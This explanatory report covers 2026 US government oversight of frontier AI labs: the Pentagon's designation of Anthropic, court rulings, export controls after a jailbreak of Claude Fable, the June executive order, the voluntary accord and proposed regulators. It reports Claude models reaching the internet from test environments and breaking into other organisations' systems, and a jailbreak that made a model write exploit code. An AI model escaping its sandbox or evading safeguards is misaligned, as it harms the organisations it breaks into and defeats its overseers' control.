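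Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a D.C. Circuit majority that included Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 depends on what a supplier does to a product, not on its motives. In his view, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if the company means well. He accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive under the narrower statute, according to the National Law Review. The two rulings are therefore compatible on what the laws mean.

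Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on a common rule of interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. Under this rule, a library ban on "stealing, hiding or otherwise removing" books does not forbid borrowing them. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should likewise cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce".

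The law's wording favours the majority's reading. When Congress wrote the 2018 law, it replaced "an adversary" in the older definition with "any person", and "subvert" with "manipulate". Courts usually presume that such changes are deliberate. Henderson's case is stronger on the consequences. The National Law Review points out that, by the majority's logic, the government could designate a software company because it can cut off customers who do not pay, or because it can send out updates. That would cover a large part of the software industry. Henderson wrote that a contractor would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

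### From the first injunction to the appeal

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as Mondaq's *The Orwell Card* recounts. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

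On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation but agreed to decide the case quickly. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, which they saw as mainly financial, but gave more weight to the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the combined effect was that Anthropic lost access to Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude, though not in their Pentagon work.

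The Pentagon's explanation of the danger changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael declared under oath that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates to the model. The government eventually accepted that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. It still feared that the company might build hidden limits into a future version and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that this "retreat" alone made the designation unlawful, according to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*.

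Katsas was less troubled by the change. At the 19 May hearing, he suggested that the Pentagon still had a real concern because the model was unpredictable. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) pointed out that AI models in general are unpredictable. Henderson said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

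### The two final rulings

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and had punished it without first giving it notice and a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had broken the procedural rules of section 3252. The law required him to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

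Lin gave Anthropic most of what it had asked for but rejected one claim, that Trump had no constitutional or statutory power to issue his order. She cancelled the designation, made the injunction permanent and refused to delay it even briefly, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that Lin specified that her order did not require the government to use Anthropic.

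The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority thought Hegseth had good reason to worry about how Claude would behave. Restrictions in the model had already stopped government users from completing some tasks, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He also held that the government's need for speed justified acting before Anthropic could respond, because the company could contest the decision afterwards.

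Lin had described similar evidence very differently. The refusals the government cited in her court occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in the military operation while talking to a Pentagon software vendor, but Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

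Katsas's worry is still reasonable, because Anthropic does train limits into its models and could do so again. But the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it and decides when to do so. If it found unacceptable limits, it could keep the old version or buy from someone else.

### Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech?

To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government harmed it, and that the speech led to the harm. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected and that the government's measures were harmful enough to count, but they disagreed about whether the advocacy led to the measures.

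Lin relied heavily on Michael's memo. Besides the remark about the press, Michael had written that Anthropic "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon and had used the negotiations for its public relations. Lin treated these passages as direct evidence that speech had motivated the designation. The two usage restrictions had been in force for about two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude, and nobody had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until newspapers began covering the talks. Lin also thought that announcing a punishment on social media before anyone had assessed the risk made little sense except as a warning to others.

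Katsas used a similar timeline to reach the opposite conclusion. His reasoning appears at length in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it the July 2025 contract, went on negotiating after Amodei's January essay, and acted only when the talks failed. Hegseth's post had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling", but Katsas thought such language is seldom a good guide to whether an official action is lawful. He read the post as a complaint about Anthropic's refusal to give the military full access. Henderson did not rule on the speech claim because she would have decided the case for Anthropic on the statute alone.

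Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the two cases. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713, while Lin also had to judge Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, which went far beyond the Pentagon's contracts. At the preliminary stage, she noted that Trump's ban would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Lin also considered evidence from outside the Pentagon's official file, including Michael's email of 4 March. She doubted that he would have tried to close a deal with a company he really thought might sabotage the military.

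The courts also placed the burden of proof differently. Under Lin's test, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin's test makes it much easier for a company to win when officials have mixed motives.

These differences do not fully explain the conflict. Hegseth made both designations at the same time and over the same dispute, yet Lin found one retaliatory and Katsas found that the other was not. The timing of Amodei's public statement cannot settle whether they were retaliatory, because he refused the contract term and criticised the government in the same document. The ultimatum of 24 February supports Katsas, because Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept the term and there is no sign that he demanded its silence.

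Lin concluded, however, that accepting the term would not have saved Anthropic, because the government's lawyers had told her that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. Her reasoning seems less convincing, because Hegseth had made his threat conditional on the company's refusal, and his statement at the time is better evidence of his motives than what lawyers argued months later.

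Anthropic would therefore probably have faced some kind of exclusion even if it had refused the term quietly. But Michael's memo is hard to explain unless publicity played a part, and a contract dispute with the Pentagon does not explain a ban covering every federal agency. Speech probably affected the severity of the response more than whether there was one.

It also matters legally whether the refusal counts as speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that punishing someone for refusing to take part in something they object to is not automatically punishment for speech. On that view, Anthropic needed separate evidence that the administration disliked its opinions. The essay cites insults from Trump and Hegseth as such evidence and describes them as close to an admission.

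### Could the Pentagon simply have stopped buying?

The best case for the Pentagon is that a supplier should not be able to limit lawful military operations. Elected officials answer for how the armed forces fight, and Congress can change the law if it thinks the military has too much freedom. An AI company answers to neither voters nor soldiers. Commanders also need to know in advance that a system will work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

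As an example of this problem, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If his account is accurate, the arrangement would have been impractical in an emergency. But exceptions would have made the limits more flexible, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

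Anthropic's strongest argument is that if Pentagon officials disliked the terms or distrusted the model, they could have taken the ordinary step of ending the contract and buying from someone else. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that this was the kind of less intrusive measure the law requires officials to consider. Sharon Swingle, for the government, replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months.

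The government's better reason for not relying on termination was that many contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military, so ending the Pentagon's own agreement would not have removed it from those products. Lin was unpersuaded, partly because Michael's memo had not given this reason and partly because ordinary purchasing rules already restrict the use of barred subcontractors. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break", because checking every use of Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

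Katsas also doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic more than a normal termination would have. He reasoned that if the Pentagon had ended the contract and given the same security reasons, it would have damaged the company's reputation to a similar degree. He noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen sharply since the exclusion. But Lin's injunction had held back the broadest measures since March, so the valuation is poor evidence of the effect they would have had.

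The government's later conduct also weakens its case. In April it discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities had just become public. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model. Officials might reasonably accept a risky supplier for an ability they cannot get elsewhere, but Hegseth had certified that no measure short of exclusion was reasonably available.

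The principle that elected officials decide how the military fights is a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms and to remove Claude from systems where the two limits might matter. It is a much weaker reason to treat the company as a possible saboteur, because a supplier that openly states what it will not do gives the military time to find a replacement.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers practically every government contractor. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the law's notice requirements and that the judges had ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

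The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept if the majority's reading extends to ordinary software updates. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the other judges could also take up the argument in Henderson's dissent.

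Both rulings apply unless a court changes them. Lin's judgment blocks the government-wide ban, the boycott and the section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on defence contracts. Contractors may not use Claude "as part of the performance" of a contract that includes the ban, but the National Law Review notes that this phrase is unclear. It might cover a personnel or accounting program that runs on Claude and supports defence work only indirectly. Some contractors may decide it is safest to drop Anthropic altogether, as Hegseth's boycott would have required.

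## How did the US government come to influence who gets new models?

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic limited what the military and its contractors could use. Within a few months, federal officials were also influencing which private companies could use the newest models. They mostly made requests, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order.

### Models that find software flaws

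Officials began to care about access because Claude Mythos could find unknown flaws in software. It matters who gets such a model first, because the people who maintain the software can use it to find and fix flaws, but criminals and spies can use it to find the same flaws and break in.

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology became more widely available, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic called this scheme Project Glasswing, and OpenAI set up a similar one, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. The two companies chose the members themselves and often included large business customers, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

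Two private firms were therefore deciding which companies and agencies got a head start on repairs. Trump had set out on his first day in office to free AI from government constraints. Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that by early May 2026 his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump withdrew an early version of an AI security order amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The White House reportedly cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

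Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives its full text. Officials had 60 days to design a scheme that works roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
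3. If the model counts, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer.

Participation is voluntary, and the order sets no penalty for declining. Under one clause, the scheme cannot be read as authority for mandatory licences or approvals. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that David Sacks secured this limit because he thought licensing would favour the biggest laboratories. But the order leaves intact all of agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

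### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. The researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

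An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, then turned to export controls. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statements of 12 and 30 June, and it is unclear whether officials made the request before or after the launch.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that foreign military intelligence would use them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of this concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

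Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration to express concern, Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*.

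Negotiations took about two and a half weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to his letter, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the Amazon technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

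By then Anthropic had promised to give the government early access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

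### OpenAI's limited release and Gold Eagle

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It had shown the model to the government beforehand, and officials had asked for the limit. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the arrangement as a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part, which does not necessarily mean that the government had approved each one.

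The June order had also called for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross announced on 14 July that the clearinghouse had started work under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon set it up in consultation with AI companies, and the government is building its platform with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Developers can voluntarily submit models for assessment before release, according to *백악관, 사이버 보안 민관협력 허브 '골드이글' 출범*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun.

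Three days later CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest models. CNBC was also told that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies' access, and that schemes like Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval for their partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

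CNBC's sources were anonymous and were partly describing future plans. Other outlets repeated the story, but this added little evidence if they relied on the same sources, as Constantin (2026) did in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The official's denial is also narrower than it first appears, because a laboratory could be free to release a model to the public whenever it likes and still need the government's agreement on who gets it early. The June order itself makes the choice of early partners a joint decision. But the denial was wrong about the previous few weeks, because Commerce had decided exactly which organisations could use Mythos 5.

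### How a voluntary scheme can bind

At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's export chief, replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway, S&P Global reported.

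A laboratory might then comply without an order or a threat, because it can work out for itself that refusing could cost more than waiting. Suppose a 30-day wait would cost it $50 million in sales and export controls would cost it $1 billion. If refusing to wait makes controls even 10 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of refusing is $100 million, twice the cost of waiting.

It is doubtful that export law covers remote use of a model, but a laboratory would lose sales for as long as a lawsuit took, even if it won. OpenAI and Anthropic had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which made a sudden shutdown especially costly.

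Government contracts give officials further leverage. On 5 June a national security directive ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House. The directive covered usage restrictions, not early access, but along with the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, it showed laboratories that they could lose government business in a dispute. Laboratories also face a milder form of pressure. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests that taking part may become an industry norm. Customers might then distrust a laboratory that stayed out.

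It is hard to tell from a laboratory's behaviour whether it is cooperating freely, because one that shares the government's worries and one that fears an order may both hand over their models. The best test is what happens to a laboratory that refuses. If one declined a review, or gave a model to a partner officials disliked, and nothing happened to it, that would be good evidence that the scheme is voluntary.

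Anthropic's experience in June comes closest to such a test. If the official who spoke to Axios was right, Anthropic refused a request and soon received an order. But officials also had a report of a jailbreak, so they might have acted even against a more helpful company. The evidence of compulsion would be stronger if the government imposed controls on a laboratory that had refused a review but had no known security problem, or spared a cooperative laboratory with a similar jailbreak. Records of the conversations would also help, particularly if they showed that officials mentioned export controls while asking for a delay.

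On the evidence so far, Anthropic was clearly under compulsion from 12 to 30 June, and it made its later promises while Commerce could still keep Anthropic's best models offline. OpenAI's case is less clear. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened it, and it may have judged the delay sensible. But OpenAI made its decision while a government order was keeping its main rival's newest model unavailable, and it said openly that such a process kept good tools from people who needed them.

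### A quick response to a real danger?

Supporters of the June controls can point out that the danger was real. Mythos could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only Fable's safeguards kept the same abilities from the public. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock many of those abilities at once. An official told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, while the government strengthened its own systems. No legislature could have acted that quickly, and Commerce withdrew the controls once Anthropic had improved its safeguards.

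However, the jailbreak that prompted the controls seems to have been minor. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other researchers with access to the Amazon report could check it. The company also says that researchers at CAISI, as the government's testing centre was then called, found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. If that is right, the case for an emergency shutdown was weak, though officials may not have known this on 12 June.

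The controls were also poorly matched to the danger. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one, yet the order covered only foreigners. The order also cut off security workers in allied countries. The European Union had obtained an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. Commerce could have asked for a fix to Fable while leaving Mythos with its existing partners, who were using it to repair software.

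### Unpublished criteria

Critics object even more to the way officials made these decisions. Kessler told Congress that other departments did not review the June letter and that the law did not require them to. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the same hearing that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), but another laboratory could not tell from this what its own model would have to do.

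Large laboratories saw the White House's unpublished testing framework, but the White House largely left out developers of open-source models, whose software anyone can copy and change. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that groups on the left and right wanted the framework published. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that critics also sued federal agencies over it. The complaint that secrecy favors incumbents seems fair, because a firm that knows the test can prepare for it, while a small rival may not learn of a problem until officials contact it.

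A columnist in Semafor's *View* partly defended the secrecy. He argued that safety testing is still too immature for the government to have much to hide, and that the scheme's real use is to give officials an early look at new hacking abilities, which they would want to keep private anyway. This is a reasonable argument for classifying the test, since attackers could learn from its details, but not for hiding the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The government could tell a hospital or a bank how to qualify without revealing how the NSA measures a model's hacking skills.

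The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar separation of the two. It would have the government's standards agency publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do. It also objects that the director of the NSA both helps to set the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It would add federally funded research centres as independent assessors and leave the final decision to government agencies. This would take extra time, but much less than passing a new law.

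### Sacks's warning and Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July, the same day as the CNBC report. K3 had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, and beat them on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks called this "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He argued that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down.

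The June controls cannot explain K3's success, because they lasted only 18 days and Moonshot must have begun work on the model earlier. Sacks's warning makes more sense as a prediction about what repeated delays would do. Customers who cannot rely on access to American models may keep a Chinese one in reserve. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes. But he thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

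K3 also affects how much time a review can provide. It appeared 38 days after Fable, so if a full 30-day review had delayed Fable's launch, only about a week would have separated the two. But Glasswing partners had been using an earlier Mythos since April, and a model can match Fable's general performance without matching Mythos at hacking. The shorter the American lead in hacking ability, the stronger the case for giving defenders a new model at once while officials test it.

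The administration has not decided how to treat foreign models with similar abilities. People who spoke to Politico said its reviews would cover only American developers' top products. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Thomas and colleagues it was unclear how officials would handle Chinese models on the American market that are equally dangerous and have fewer safeguards. A company that loses access to an American model during a review could switch to a foreign one that no American official has tested.

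## How can the state oversee laboratories that stay private?

In mid-2026 the US government influenced the release of new models through private requests and an export law that Congress wrote for other purposes. Americans have tried or proposed four methods of oversight that are more settled: promises by the companies, government testing by agreement, an industry-funded body under government supervision, and an agency with powers set by statute. The industry-funded body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers.

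| | Voluntary accord | Testing by CAISSI | FINRA-style body | Statutory agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The companies, under four broad headings | The White House, in an unpublished framework | A mostly independent board under federal supervision | Congress, with an agency adding the detail |
| Who inspects | Company staff and an auditor the company chooses | Government scientists | The body's testers, working with federal agencies | The agency, or private evaluators it authorises |
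| What inspectors see | What the company shows them | Models the company submits | The most capable models, up to 30 days before release | Models, safety records and possibly daily work inside the company |
| What they can stop | Nothing | Nothing on their own authority | At first nothing, later a release in the US market | A release, and possibly training or internal use |
| How it could fail | A company breaks its promise and nobody outside finds out | Officials bury a finding, or a laboratory withholds a model | The firms that pay for the tests weaken them | Reviews are slow, political or aimed at the wrong danger |

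### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) The six were Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic), according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised four layers of control:

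1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
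4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the staff and the auditors.

Large banks organise their risk management in much the same way, but government supervisors can inspect a bank and punish it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but PYMNTS reported that it carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. It also has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor or keep a bad report to itself. Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa* noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would check that companies comply.

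The promises may still have some effect. A director who has received a written warning cannot easily claim ignorance in a later lawsuit, and a state attorney general could sue a company that publicly claimed to have controls it lacked. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu.

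Its main weakness is that outsiders still depend on the companies to report their own failures. Before the signing, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Some of the organisations that AI models broke into that summer never noticed, so the public would probably not have heard about these break-ins if the laboratories had not reported them.

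### Government testing by agreement

The government can check private laboratories' models itself through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Its scientists examine models before release for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They don't profit from a launch, and they can compare models from rival companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration. But CAISI cannot require laboratories to submit models, and it cannot block a release. Laboratories grant outside testers access one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A laboratory that expects a bad result can offer less access.

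Until June 2026, CAISSI also published assessments of how models performed. Then National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing them while they carried out the June executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House also made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Security may justify withholding some details, but the government could still publish a general verdict.

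Political control of the centre has also tightened. The director who resigned after only days in April was a former Anthropic researcher, and some officials thought the White House had forced the resignation because of its feud with the company. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the centre. According to CNA, the three senior CAISSI officials due to move to the White House in October were to report to them. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

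In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* revealed that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two anonymous former officials. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or soften findings to please the industry. Neither AP nor the other reports describe a case of this happening, but an outsider would struggle to detect one because the centre no longer publishes its work and informal reporting may leave few records.

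Voluntary testing also puts careful companies at a disadvantage when their rivals release models untested. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues list avoiding this problem as one of their five criteria for good AI policy. Voluntary testing can meet that criterion only if every serious competitor takes part.

### A FINRA for AI

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes rules for brokerage firms, examines the firms and fines those that break the rules. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

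Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and a model that scored above a threshold would count as a "frontier" model. Its developer would share it for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test it. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats, and signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards.

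Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body would update its tests about every three months and could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the danger became serious enough. Models below the threshold, including most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

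The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The White House was already reviewing a related proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a body that would report to the SEC. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, reported that it was unclear who would fund this body, what it would test or what the SEC would do.

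An industry-funded body could have a much larger budget than CAISSI. FINRA had operating revenue of $1.62 billion in 2024, about 160 times CAISSI's annual budget. An AI body would need far fewer inspectors than FINRA, but it would have to buy a lot of computing power and compete with the laboratories for staff.

The same funding gives the laboratories influence. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* points out that the laboratories would also help design the early tests, and that Hassabis sets no date for the body to write its own. As a warning, it cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found that the regulator had sanctioned only eighteen investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering.

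An AI body might depend even more on its members than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so offending one of them usually does it little harm. If six laboratories funded an AI body, each would pay about a sixth of its budget and could seriously damage it by campaigning against it. The Council on Foreign Relations article, two of whose three writers are former government AI officials, compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. The article proposes using only neutral funding to write the standards, while letting industry pay for shared testing equipment.

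They also warn that the body would hold unreleased models from every leading laboratory, making it a prime target for foreign spies. Some of its findings would be national security secrets, which FINRA inspections have never produced.

A private regulator also raises a constitutional question, because the government may not hand its powers to a private group without keeping control of how the group uses them. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held, in a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market might need similar government review. The law professor Kevin Frazier, in a paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks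 of advanced models. If he is right, the government might lack the expertise to review the body's decisions properly. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concludes from finance that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

### Would it become a "DMV for AI"?

David Sacks, who still advises Trump on technology, attacked the FINRA idea in August as a "DMV for AI", referring to the American driving licence offices notorious for their queues. He argued that the "self-regulatory" body would really be a new government regulator that approved models before release. He predicted that models would wait in line for testing, as drugs and aircraft wait years for approval, and that China would win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes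 these remarks at length. In June, Sacks had said that America led China by only six to nine months and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

Sacks is right that the body would in effect be a regulator once its tests became mandatory. Whether it would cause the queues he warns about depends on its staff and deadlines. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. If a single team reviewed them one at a time, spending 30 days on each, Google's models alone would occupy it for four months. With four teams, no model would wait more than 30 days. A body with CAISSI's budget might well cause such queues.

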